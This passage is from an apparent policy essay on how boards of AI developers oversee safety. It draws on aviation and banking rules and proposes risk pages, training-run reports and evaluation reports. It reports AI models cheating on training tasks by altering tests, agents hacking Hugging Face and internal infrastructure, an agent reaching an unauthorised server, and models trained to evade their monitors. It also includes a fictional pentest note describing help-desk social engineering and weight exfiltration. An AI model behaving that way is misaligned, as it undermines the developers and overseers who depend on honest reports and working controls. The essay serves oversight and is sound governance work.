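ICAO thinks alert levels work best for purely technical systems with plenty of data, such as aircraft engines, and less well where people interact with the technology. AI developers have plenty of data, but their systems keep changing. If a company replaces its main model every six weeks, last year's mean covers eight or nine earlier models. By the time a rate has been too high for three months, the company may have retired two models that contributed to it.

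Faster measurement helps somewhat. A developer with millions of conversations a day could calculate a baseline for a new model in a week or two. But it would have no baseline at release, when attackers are looking for weaknesses and the company knows least about the model.

For safeguards on models, it would be better to derive a fixed limit from the board's risk tolerance. In the earlier worked example, safeguards had to stop 99% of attempted attacks. If the previous model's safeguards stopped 95% and the new model's stop 97%, a method based on past performance would register an improvement. A fixed limit would cause an alert before release. Different indicators therefore need different alert levels:

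| Indicator | Alert level | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security fixes past their deadline | Mean and SD of past months | Frequent, and depends on staff and procedures that change slowly |
| Share of staged attacks that get past the safeguards | Fixed limit based on the risk tolerance | A new model has no history |
| An agent enters an outsider's system without permission | A single event | Too rare and too serious to average |

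### Whether safety management systems work

The evidence that safety management systems prevent accidents is thin. Matthew Thomas reviewed the research for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau in 2012 and found few good studies. These tended to link well-implemented systems with better safety, but their findings differed on which parts mattered. Companies that put real effort into such a system probably also care more about safety, so it is hard to tell whether the system itself makes them safer.

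The safety record of American passenger airlines is also inconclusive. They had no major crash between February 2009 and January 2025, but they did not have to comply with Part 5 until 2018, so the rule can explain little of that record. Some had voluntarily adopted an SMS before then, so the systems themselves may have helped.

A written safety management system (SMS) can also exist for years without much effect. In 2013 a runaway oil train killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Canadian investigators found that the railway had written its SMS in 2002 but had not begun to implement it until 2010, and that the system was still not working effectively at the time of the accident.

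**The Boeing panel.** After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture and of the staff who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The panel started work in 2023, read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and interviewed more than 250 people. The FAA published the panel's report in February 2024, a few weeks after a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight.

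Boeing had promised a safety management system in a 2015 settlement with the FAA, and the panel found that its written procedures reflected the ICAO and FAA frameworks. However, many employees could not explain the system's purpose or their own role in it. The procedures were complicated and kept changing. Employees had trouble telling the safety metrics apart, and some doubted that the system would last. The panel described a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

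Directors who read only the documents would have had little reason to worry. The FAA (2026) tells inspectors that an SMS should be part of the existing business and not a separate system, which is hard to judge from a manual. An AI company's board could have its internal auditors ask 30 randomly chosen engineers to name the accountable executive, the indicator closest to their own work and that indicator's alert level. If most can't, the system exists mainly on paper.

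### How Britain holds bank executives responsible

British banking rules go further than aviation rules by making individual managers answer to the state. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016, regulators must approve people for the most senior posts before they start. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of who is responsible for what, so that no area is left unassigned. When a bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager if they prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

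In a rare fine against an individual executive, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 in 2023. When the bank moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many lost access to their accounts. Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without adequately checking them. An executive who accepts a testing team's word that a model is safe could make a similar mistake.

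AI developers have no regulator of this kind. A board could achieve part of the effect by writing the statement of responsibilities into the executive's contract and reserving the right to take back several years of bonuses if the executive ignored an alert or withheld it from the directors. Losing stock awards would be a larger penalty than a fine of £81,620, which is small relative to executive pay at an AI company.

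### The safety officers AI companies have named

ICAO defines aviation's accountable executive as a single, identifiable person. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to that post, but shares the final decision on risk assessments with the chief executive. When two people share a decision, each can later say they relied on the other. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Kaplan knew the models very well, but he also helped lead the research that the policy was meant to restrain. ICAO tells companies to avoid this kind of conflict when they choose a safety manager.

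Since 2023, OpenAI has had a head of preparedness who leads its work on catastrophic risks. The job changed hands more than once, and the company was publicly advertising it in December 2025. The chief executive ordinarily decides on releases, so he is the accountable executive in practice, whether or not OpenAI uses the term. Elon Musk reportedly held that everyone at xAI was responsible for safety, which is the opposite of the aviation approach.

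The accounts of the White House accord describe monitoring teams, auditors and a board committee, but no single person responsible for all of this work. A company could appoint everyone the accord asks for and still have no one person the directors could hold to account.

### Draft duties for an AI developer

An AI developer's board could adopt the following duties, which combine Part 5's conditions with the reporting to directors that Part 5 lacks. The accountable executive:

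1. can stop any training run, internal deployment or release, and only the board can reverse that decision;
2. controls the budget, staff and computing time for safety testing and security, and tells the board about any request from the safety teams that was refused;
3. proposes risk limits to the board and may not exceed them without its approval;
4. names an owner for each indicator and sets its alert level before the first reading;
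5. tells the board about every alert and every change to an alert level or to the way the company calculates an indicator;
6. signs each board risk report, confirming that it omits nothing the executive knows to be important;
7. maintains a confidential channel for employees' concerns and gives the board committee a summary at least every six months; and
8. names a deputy with the same powers for any absence.

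The executive can delegate the work behind these duties, but not the decisions in the first three or the signature in the sixth.

The second duty may cause the most arguments, because safety teams need computing time that the company could use to train or sell models. An executive who can't allocate that time doesn't really control the resources. A record of refused requests would also be a useful leading indicator. If the safety teams ask for 10,000 processor hours every month and receive 9,000, then 7,000, then 4,000, directors can see the trend long before the teams have to skip a test.

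### The chief executive or a separate officer

Under Part 5's conditions, the chief executive is usually the only candidate, because nobody else can move staff and computing time between products and safety. A chief executive who holds the post also can't later blame a subordinate for a lack of resources. At a conglomerate such as Alphabet, the head of the AI division may not control the data centers or corporate security, so the post would probably have to go to the head of the whole company.

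The argument against naming the chief executive is that they have the strongest reasons to release a model, because investors, customers and employees with stock all expect it. The same person would decide whether to launch and write the report on whether launching was safe. OpenAI's former directors said that their chief executive had given them inaccurate information about safety processes, and naming him the responsible executive would not have fixed that.

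An officer other than the chief executive would have more time for the work and probably more expertise, but might have no real power. Boeing appointed a chief aerospace safety officer in 2021, but other executives still ran the factories. If the officer recommends a delay and the chief executive refuses, the officer is accountable for the chief executive's decision.

AI companies should make the chief executive accountable and appoint a separate safety officer as a check. Aviation divides the work this way, but its safety manager reports to the accountable executive, who may be the source of the problem. At an AI company, the safety officer should also meet the board committee without the chief executive present and be able to attach a written dissent to any board risk report. The committee should approve the officer's appointment, pay and dismissal. This approval matters most where the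 chief executive dominates the board, as at Meta, because a safety officer is unlikely to disagree in writing with a chief executive who can fire them.

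## Assembling a report without sensitive material

The executive who signs a board risk report has to decide what goes into it, how long it should be and which secrets to leave out. Banks have worked on the first two problems since the 2008 crisis, which showed that their computer systems could not give a full picture of their risks. Banking rules offer little guidance on secrecy, so AI developers will have to work out for themselves what to withhold.

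### What bank supervisors ask for

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes standards for bank regulators around the world, published its principles on risk data and risk reporting in January 2013. Bankers call the document BCBS 239. Eleven of its 14 principles apply to banks and the rest to their supervisors. These parts matter most for a board's report:

- Accuracy: the bank checks its reports against the underlying data and explains known errors. It can use estimates if it sets expectations for how reliable they must be.
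- Completeness: the report covers every significant risk, using data from all parts of the group.
- Timeliness: the bank can produce the figures soon enough for someone to act on them.
- Clarity: the people who receive the report can understand it and use it to make decisions.
- Frequency: the schedule depends on how quickly each risk can change, and reports come more often in a crisis.
- Distribution: the right people get the report promptly, and it stays confidential.

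The Committee also wants reports to compare figures with the bank's limits, recommend action where appropriate, and give the status of measures already agreed. Figures get more condensed as they move up an organization, so directors need more explanation than department heads do. The board is responsible for deciding what information it needs and for telling management when a report falls short. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's directors neither decided what information they needed nor told management when reports fell short.

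### Two banks out of 31

The largest banks were supposed to comply by 2016. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) covered 31 of them, using data from June 2022, and found that only two fully complied with every principle. There was no principle that all 31 fully complied with.

Supervisors graded each bank from 1 to 4 on each principle, and most banks still earned a 3 ("largely" compliant) or a 4. But the average grade rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022, according to a PwC analysis cited by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. Grades for timeliness and report accuracy fell, although supervisors may just have been inspecting more closely.

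Many banks still had old, incompatible computer systems and staff who assembled figures by hand. Several lacked common definitions and could not trace a figure back to its source. The programs to fix this were often underfunded, and boards paid them too little attention. Some banks considered themselves fully compliant while in the middle of years-long repairs to their data. A board should therefore not rely on the people who produce a report to judge its quality.

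The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) gives no new count but describes the same trouble tracing figures and producing special reports at short notice.

AI developers are younger than banks and have fewer old systems to replace, but their test results are probably scattered across research teams that each define success differently. Agreeing on definitions will be easier now than after ten years of growth.

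### How much directors read

The average board pack, the papers directors get before a meeting, was 220 pages long in 2025, up 27% from 2019, according to *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026). Directors reportedly spend about four hours on it, or 65 seconds a page. At that pace, Anthropic's 186-page August Risk Report would take almost three and a half of those four hours.

In the same research, 63% of respondents were not confident that the board had fully read its pack, and 54% thought the key messages were buried. Yet 75% found the papers easy to read. The choice of what to include seems to be a bigger problem than the writing, since 47% thought the papers had too little about what the information meant.

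Surveys elsewhere have found similar results. Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026) describes a survey in which directors at half the organizations had said in the past two years that their board materials were too long. Board packs in financial services often run to more than a thousand pages, according to ICAEW's *Information overload*. Only 13% of directors call their packs "extremely effective," according to the NACD, an American directors' association.

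Some of these numbers call for caution because Board Intelligence, which sells board reporting tools, helped produce both Pantelides's guidance and the survey that Governance Intelligence describes. Much of the data behind the guidance also comes from a self-assessment tool, which organizations unhappy with their board papers may be more likely to use.

When the people writing board packs got a clear, structured brief, 49% of directors rated their packs good or excellent, compared with 14% when they did not. Better-run companies may simply be more likely both to give clear briefs and to produce good packs. But a brief takes almost no effort, and a fixed page layout serves as one that the board only has to write once.

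### A standard page for each risk

Each major risk can have one page, with the same fields in the same order every quarter. This one is fictional:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Risk | Theft of a frontier model's weights |
| Indicator | Share of staged break-ins that security staff detect in time |
| Definition | Outside testers attempt 20 break-ins a quarter. Staff must open an investigation before the testers reach the servers that hold the weights |
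| Value | 17 of 20 (85%), as of September 30 |
| Trend | 19, 18 and 17 of 20 in the last three quarters |
| Limit | At least 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Uncertainty | The true rate could be anywhere from 62% to 97%. Real attackers may be more skilled than the testers |
| Data owner | The head of security testing, by name, with a phone number |
| What changed | Two of the three missed break-ins used contractor accounts opened since July. The new alarms that the board approved in June are a month late |
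| Decision asked of directors | Stop opening contractor accounts until detection is back to 90%, or accept a lower rate until December 31 |

The definition appears every time so that nobody can quietly change it. Without it, a manager could start counting automatic log entries as detections even if no person had read them, and the rate would rise.

The uncertainty entry shows that the decline from 19 to 17 could be chance, and a rise back to 19 next quarter could be too. Directors who want a firmer answer can ask for more tests. With 200 attempts and the same 85% result, the range would narrow to about 79% to 90%.

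The data owner should be a person, not a department. One bank in the Basel Committee's review appointed owners for its data from source to report. Anyone unsure what a figure meant asked its owner, who also had to fix any errors.

The last field can read "none, for information." If every page has that entry, though, management is probably making all the real choices before the directors see them.

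### A calendar for the reports

Some AI risks change faster than a board meets, so a quarterly report is not enough by itself. A company could send its board committee three kinds of document:

| Document | When | Length | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly figures | Five working days after the month ends | Two pages | Each indicator's value, last month's value and limit; training runs and releases planned for the next 90 days |
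| Quarterly report | A week before the committee meets | About 15 pages | A one-page summary, a page for each major risk, a free-text page, and a numbered list of sensitive findings |
| Event notice | Within 24 hours of an alert or serious incident | Half a page, then updates | What happened, what is still unknown, what management has stopped or changed, and when the next update will come |

The monthly figures should have no commentary, because executives would want to polish it and that would delay the figures. If a number is missing, the sheet should show a gap and the reason for it.

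At the average director's pace, a 15-page quarterly report takes 16 minutes to read, so directors have time to read it twice. Pantelides recommends that the summary answer the main questions immediately and make clear what the board has to do. She warns that strict page limits tend to push material into appendices. A company could put that material in a separate archive that directors can consult.

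Only 48% of organizations always get board papers to directors five working days before a meeting, partly because authors wait for newer data. A fixed cutoff date for data removes that reason for delay. If it matches the date used for legally required filings, the company also avoids having two sets of numbers.

The first event notice after an incident will contain mistakes, which is acceptable if the notice marks what is unconfirmed. To avoid waiting a week, as Boeing's directors did, a board can make an unannounced request for a notice about an imaginary theft and time the response. Some bank supervisors run similar "fire drills," and the Basel Committee suggests that banks practice producing special reports in good times.

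### Rewriting a sensitive finding

Suppose the security team receives this fictional test result:

> On October 6 we phoned the help desk, posed as a contractor and got the password for account EVAL-07 reset. That account gave us access to server K12, which had held a working key to the weight storage since May 3. Over the backup line, which has no transfer cap, we could have copied all of Heron in nine hours. No alarm sounded, and K12 keeps no login records.

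This would be a set of instructions for a thief, so it can't go into a report that a dozen people will read. A manager in a hurry might write, "Testing identified an access control issue, which the security team is addressing." That is true, but no director could do anything with it. A better version keeps the consequences and drops the method:

> In October, outside testers gained access that would have let them copy the weights of our most capable model within a day. They needed no inside help and no rare skills, and our staff did not notice. The weakness had existed since May. Because we lack some login records, we cannot rule out that someone else used it. We have fixed two of its causes and will fix the third by November 14. Until then we do not meet the board's limit on weight security.

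The names of the account, the server and the model are gone, along with the phone trick and the backup line. Six facts have to survive any such rewriting:

- the worst thing an attacker could have done;
- the skill, time and inside help it would have taken;
- how long the weakness existed, and whether staff noticed the test;
- whether a real attacker may have used it, and how sure the company is;
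- what remains unfixed, and until when; and
- which of the board's limits it affects.

For anything not on the list, the Basel Committee's standard for accuracy is a good guide, under which an omission may be material if it could influence the decisions of the report's users. Leaving out the server's name would not change directors' decisions, but leaving out the fact that testers had found the same weakness a year earlier might.

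Uncertainty is easy to lose in rewriting, as Anthropic's public statement about how much AI speeds up its research showed.

Even the safer version would interest a thief, because it shows that the weights are poorly protected until November 14. Nearly all the organizations in the survey that Governance Intelligence describes send out board papers through an online portal, but this page should stay out of the portal until the last fix is done. Directors can read it on paper at a meeting and hand it back.

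### Letting someone check the original

Most directors never need to see the original, but they need to know that someone independent of management can. A cleared director, one who has passed a background check and agreed to strict handling rules, could do this, as could an outside expert under the same conditions. The route might work as follows:

1. The security team stores the original under a reference number and computes a digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. Both appear in the board's version.
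2. The board committee, not management, chooses the reader.
3. The reader sees the original on company premises, without a phone or a camera, and can question the testers with no manager in the room.
4. The reader tells the committee in writing whether the board's version keeps all six facts and describes the severity fairly.

The reader should also pick a few findings at random from the full list, including those that management thought too minor for the board. Suppose there are 40 findings a quarter, management has played down five of them, and the reader checks four. For a few days' work, the reader has a 43% chance of catching at least one of the five in a single quarter and an 89% chance over a year.

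This arrangement has drawbacks. Each reader is another person a spy could bribe or deceive, and the other directors may stop thinking about security because a colleague has looked into it. A director without technical training could also read the original and miss what is important, so a board with no technical expert among its members should hire one.

### Whether companies should share a format

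A common format across the industry would make omissions easier to spot. Few readers notice when a memo doesn't mention uncertainty, but an empty box labeled "uncertainty" is obvious. A common format would also let anyone who sees more than one company's reports compare them. Directors rarely do, but a regulator might, and so might an auditor who works for several developers.

Without an agreement, the formats will probably diverge. Londono described the White House accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, but the commitments Stan listed only require each company to have its own minimum internal standards by the end of January. The six companies could each define a serious incident differently. Even within a single bank, the lack of common definitions has made it harder to combine systems and find errors.

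The argument against a standard is that it would be premature. Nobody knows which indicators warn of an AI catastrophe, and a format agreed in 2027 would mostly reflect what people worried about in 2026. Managers who have completed the standard report may stop looking for risks it leaves out. BP had good indicators for its refineries by 2010, but they did not help it prevent the Deepwater Horizon oil well blowout that year. Companies negotiating a format would also be tempted to choose measures that make them all look good.

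The Basel Committee found that supervisors encourage banks to take different paths to improving their data systems and "are not looking for convergence to a single approach." This supports the skeptics less than it seems to, because it doesn't concern the content of reports. The 2013 principles let each bank design its own reports but list some topics the reports should include, such as stress test results.

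AI developers could likewise agree now on the fields of the standard page and on definitions for a few serious events, such as the theft of weights or an agent breaking into an outsider's system. Each company would choose its other indicators. The oil industry's four-tier standard has much the same split, with common definitions for the worst releases and local measures for the rest. The developers would need a yearly review, since the list of serious events will grow.

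### A page for what the indicators miss

Every quarterly report should also have a compulsory page of free text. The safety officer should write it, because the chief executive already controls the rest of the report. It can answer four questions:

- What worries you that no indicator measures?
- What did a model or an attacker do this quarter that surprised you?
- Which number in this report do you trust least?
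- What did you want to include but leave out, and why?

The Texas City refinery's 2005 safety plan included a prediction that someone would die. A page like this would have given the people who made that prediction a way to warn BP's directors.

The page could turn into boilerplate. To prevent this, the committee should not accept "nothing to report" as an answer, and it can discuss this page first, before anyone is tired. If the same worry appears three quarters in a row, management should either create an indicator for it or explain why it can't.

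## Reporting on training runs

Directors need separate reports on each large training run: one before it starts, short updates during it, and one soon after it ends. A quarterly page suits risks that last for years, but a training run can start, change course or end at any point in the quarter.

Language models learn in two main stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. During reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks such as fixing a faulty program, and the training software reinforces the behavior that earned a high score. A model can sometimes earn a high score by cheating, for instance by changing the test that checks the program. Christiano, the alignment researcher on OpenAI's safety committee, warns that training agents to maximize reward might lead them to seek power and hide what they have done.

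### Why a report at release comes too late

By the time a company is ready to release a model, it has already spent the money to train it, its staff may have used it for months, and thieves could have stolen the weights during that time. Problems in training can also go unnoticed for a long time. As thezvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company noticed only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

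On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7 it found preliminary evidence that one model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and moved work on it to more secure systems. Directors who waited for a release report would have learned of these events too late to influence the company's response.

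Even quarterly reports can be too slow. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic released new models in September, October and November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model, but a board can already demand one.

### What to report at each stage

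The board first has to decide which training runs must be reported. A reasonable rule would cover any run that uses more than a tenth of the computing power of the company's largest run so far. Runs that build on the same model should be counted together, or a team could avoid the rule by splitting a large run into smaller ones.

| Stage and field | Indicator and unit | Who produces it | What it cannot show |
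| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before: purpose | Intended uses, in two sentences | Head of research | Uses that people think of later |
| Before: computing power | Total calculations, as a multiple of the largest earlier run | Infrastructure team | How much better training methods will add |
| Before: predicted capabilities | Expected score on each dangerous-capability test (%), with a range | Forecasters outside the training team | Abilities that nobody tests |
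| Before: security readiness | Required controls in place and tested (%) | Security testers | Whether the controls would stop a better attacker |
| Before: stopping conditions | Number of written conditions, each with a value and a named person who can stop the run | Accountable executive | Whether that person will act |
| During: capabilities against forecast | Gap between actual and predicted scores (percentage points) | Evaluation team | Abilities that the model hides or testers fail to bring out |
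| During: cheating and other unwanted behavior | Cases per 1,000 task attempts checked | Monitoring team | Cheating that the monitors don't recognize |
| During: security events | Number of events, and hours until staff noticed each | Security team | Intrusions that nobody has noticed |
| During: departures from plan | Number of changes, and days until the safety officer knew | Project manager; internal auditors check | Whether a change is harmless |
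| After: surprises | Number of results outside the forecast range, and of behaviors nobody expected | Evaluation team | Surprises still to come |
| After: unresolved findings | Number, and days open | Safety officer | How serious each one is |

The company should send the board the first report at least two weeks before the run starts, and write the stopping conditions at the same time, because they will be much harder to agree on once it has spent most of the budget. Updates could come when the run has used a quarter, half and three-quarters of its planned computing power, with an immediate notice if the run meets a stopping condition. The final report should arrive before most employees start using the model.

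The cheating figure needs the most care because it can fall either when the model cheats less or when it cheats in ways the monitors miss. A company may cause the second by training the model to avoid setting off its monitors. It can check the monitors by planting known cheats among the attempts and counting how many are caught. If the monitors catch 80% of the planted cheats and flag 12 real ones per 1,000 attempts, the true rate is probably nearer 15 per 1,000 (12 ÷ 0.8). This estimate assumes that real cheats are as easy to spot as planted ones.

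The plan for a run should also set aside computing power for monitoring. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored, according to The Rundown AI. Anthropic aims to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems. Auditors could use such logs to check the monitoring team's count.

### How forecasts from smaller runs work

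To forecast a large run, a company trains several smaller models in the same way and fits a curve to the results. The most regular quantity is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It tends to follow a formula:

loss = floor + a × (computing power)^(−b)

The floor is the part of the loss that more computing power can't remove. The company estimates it, along with a and b, from the small runs. Suppose the floor is 1.5, and runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power have losses of 2.50, 2.30 and 2.14. The part above the floor shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase in computing power, from 1.00 to 0.80 to 0.64, so a run with 10,000 units should have a loss of about 1.91. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

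Directors care about what the model will be able to do, which is harder to predict. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to break into a network. If its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of breaking in rises from 11% to 60%. Forecasters who tested small models only on the whole task would have seen mostly failures, so they should also test each step separately.

Forecasts of the RL stage rest on less evidence. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast remarked to Amodei that there was no publicly known scaling law for it, meaning no formula like the one above. Forecasters can instead use the trend across earlier models, but recent trends have changed quickly.

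In March 2025, the length of the tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every seven months. Anthropic later put the doubling time closer to four months, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. Over a year, the slower trend multiplies task length by 3.3 and the faster one by 8. If the faster trend holds, a forecast based on the slower one would be too low by a factor of about 2.4 after one year and 6 after two. Anthropic's own models went from four-minute tasks with Claude 3 Opus to 12-hour tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 in about two years, which would have taken more than four years at one doubling every seven months.

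METR found a similar break in the trend at Anthropic. Brinsa reports that in METR's main analysis, scores on a combined index of many tests rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The size of the change is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included.

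These are errors in industry trends, and a company's private forecasts for a particular run may be better or worse. The board can find out by keeping a record of forecasts and results. If management gives ranges that it says have an 80% chance of containing the result, and only five of the last ten results fell inside, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow. Ranges that really had an 80% chance would miss five or more results out of ten only about 3% of the time.

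### A filled-in page

This page describes a fictional run called Juniper as of March 31, when it had used 60% of its computing power. The page contains no code, training data or weights.

| Field | Plan approved on January 12 | Status on March 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | A model for software and research agents, for internal use first | Unchanged |
| Computing power | 4 times our largest earlier run | 60% used, as planned |
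| Hacking test | 40% of tasks solved by now (80% range: 30% to 50%) | 57%, above the range |
| Biology test | 25% (80% range: 15% to 35%) | 28%, within the range |
| Security of the weights | All 24 required controls working | 23 working; one failed on March 27 |
| Cheating on training tasks | At most 10 per 1,000 attempts | 12 found; probably about 15, because monitors caught 40 of 50 planted cheats |
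| Security events | Staff notice within an hour | One. An agent reached a server it had no permission to use, and staff noticed after three hours. We have found no sign that it copied anything |
| Departures from plan | Safety officer approves each one first | The team added ten days of hacking tasks on March 5. The safety officer learned of it on March 12 |
| Unresolved findings | None older than 14 days | Three; the oldest is 19 days old. We don't know whether the added tasks explain the hacking score |
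| Stopping condition | Pause if the hacking score exceeds 55% | Met on March 29. The accountable executive paused the run that day |
| Decision asked of directors | | Keep the run paused until all 24 controls work and outside testers have retried the break-in, or end it |

The row on departures suggests that the hacking score differed from the forecast because the team trained the model on hacking without telling the person who should have approved it. A director who saw only the score might conclude that the forecasters had made a mistake. Directors should read this page only on paper until the broken control works again.

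### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the model, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. According to Rojas, Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security work, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up some of the lost time, "but far from all."

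Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use that model for capabilities research, which aims to make future models more powerful. The wait gives the company time to look for problems before the model can affect its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a legal speed limit on AI improving AI and suggested starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

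The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled both decisions. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reported that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it throughout the period when AI takes over research, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. All of these estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

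Six weeks could shrink to a few days because a company keeps using its computers for other work when it delays a run. OpenAI measured this after it restricted work on Astra in August. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, but the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%.

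The forecasters' estimate also leaves out what Anthropic mainly wanted from the delay. If the company closes serious security gaps before it has a more dangerous model to protect, the delay may be well worth it even if it postpones nothing. To judge this, Anthropic's directors would need to know:

- which security and alignment measures fell short in November, their values then and now, and the values that would let training start;
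- whether the hardware and data were ready in November, since otherwise the delay cost little;
- what the computing power set aside for the run is doing in the meantime; and
- who decides in January, and whether that person can extend the delay without the board's approval.

Directors would need to know when the 14-day wait starts, whether it restarts for each improved version, and what counts as capabilities research. They should also ask which tests the company will finish during the wait. OpenAI took months to notice its models' message board, so two weeks of ordinary use would probably not reveal a similar problem.

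### How much of the research AI does

If AI does more of the research, a flaw in one model has more chances to affect the next, and people have less time to catch it. Boards should therefore see how much of the work AI is doing. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June.

That ratio measures running time, and an hour of agent work may achieve much more or much less than an hour of human work. High-level planning still made up very little of the agents' output. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

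The amount of code written is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, calculated that this would more than double a researcher's total output if the code were as good as before (Kwa, 2026), though others at METR disagree.

Staff surveys tend to give the most impressive numbers and may be the least reliable. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but METR thought the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before and attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), METR's own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate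 them. The samples can also be small. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one of 18 researchers in an internal survey thought Anthropic's Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. With so few answers, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to 27%.

Management should also define "twice as fast." Anthropic's policy counts progress as doubled if one year brings as much as two years used to. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) by nine, a year of doubled progress multiplies it by about 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that, because they would still have to wait for computing power and for experiments to finish.

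Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of this kind in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and recommend using them together. They worry about an "oversight gap," the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. They suggest that companies wanting to track this gap begin with three measures: how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time, and what AI systems have permission to do.

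A board could start with the ratio of agent to human work and the time people spend checking the agents' work. At OpenAI's ratio in August, agents did almost 25 hours of work for every eight hours a researcher worked. If researchers spent a fifth of their day on review, they would spend less than four minutes on each hour of agent work. Automated checks can cover some of the rest, but directors should ask who makes sure those checks work.

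## Reporting on capability evaluations

A report on a training run can give the result of a hacking test as a single percentage in one row. That may be enough to decide whether to pause the run. Before the company deploys the finished model, directors need to know what the percentage measures and how much to trust it.

### From a threat to a score

An evaluation starts with a threat, such as a particular kind of attacker who uses the model to cause a particular harm. Testers write tasks that the attacker would have to complete, work to draw out the model's best performance, and count its successes. They then compare the score with a threshold that the company fixed in advance and reach a conclusion. The board's page should have a row for each step, because a mistake in any of them can make the score misleading. This example is fictional:

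| Step | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Threat | Criminals with ordinary hacking skills use the model to shut down a hospital's computers |
| Tasks | 100 break-ins on copies of hospital systems. An outside firm wrote them and has never published them |
| Effort | Three engineers spent two weeks improving the model's tools and instructions. Safeguards were off. Each task could use up to $500 of computing |
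| Score | 12 of 100 (12%). The true rate is probably between 7% and 20% |
| Limit | 15% |
| Conclusion | Unresolved. We will treat the limit as crossed until we have run 500 more tasks |
| Main doubt | The model was still making progress on some tasks when it reached the $500 cap |

The first row involves the most guesswork. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data." Directors should ask which threats the testers considered and which they left out.

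In the last row, the testers must write down their own doubts. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) similarly requires each in-depth evaluation to include a statement on how robust the method is, what it assumes, and any concerns about its validity.

For the conclusion, a company could choose from a few standard phrases. OpenAI used a good one in August 2026, when it wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking. This wording lets a company take precautions before it has proof. But the same phrase could also stay in the reports for a year, so management should say which test would settle the question and when to expect the result.

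### Why a score can be too low

A model needs software around it, which testers call a harness, to run commands, keep notes and recover from errors. A poor harness can make a model look much less capable than it is. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reported in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap harness then closed the gap. A director who had seen only the first ranking would have badly underestimated the other models.

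Short time limits have a similar effect. Testers often limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model can read and write. According to the blog monkfrom.earth, GPT-5.5 was still improving after 100 million tokens when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated attack. A report should present a score obtained under such a limit as a minimum.

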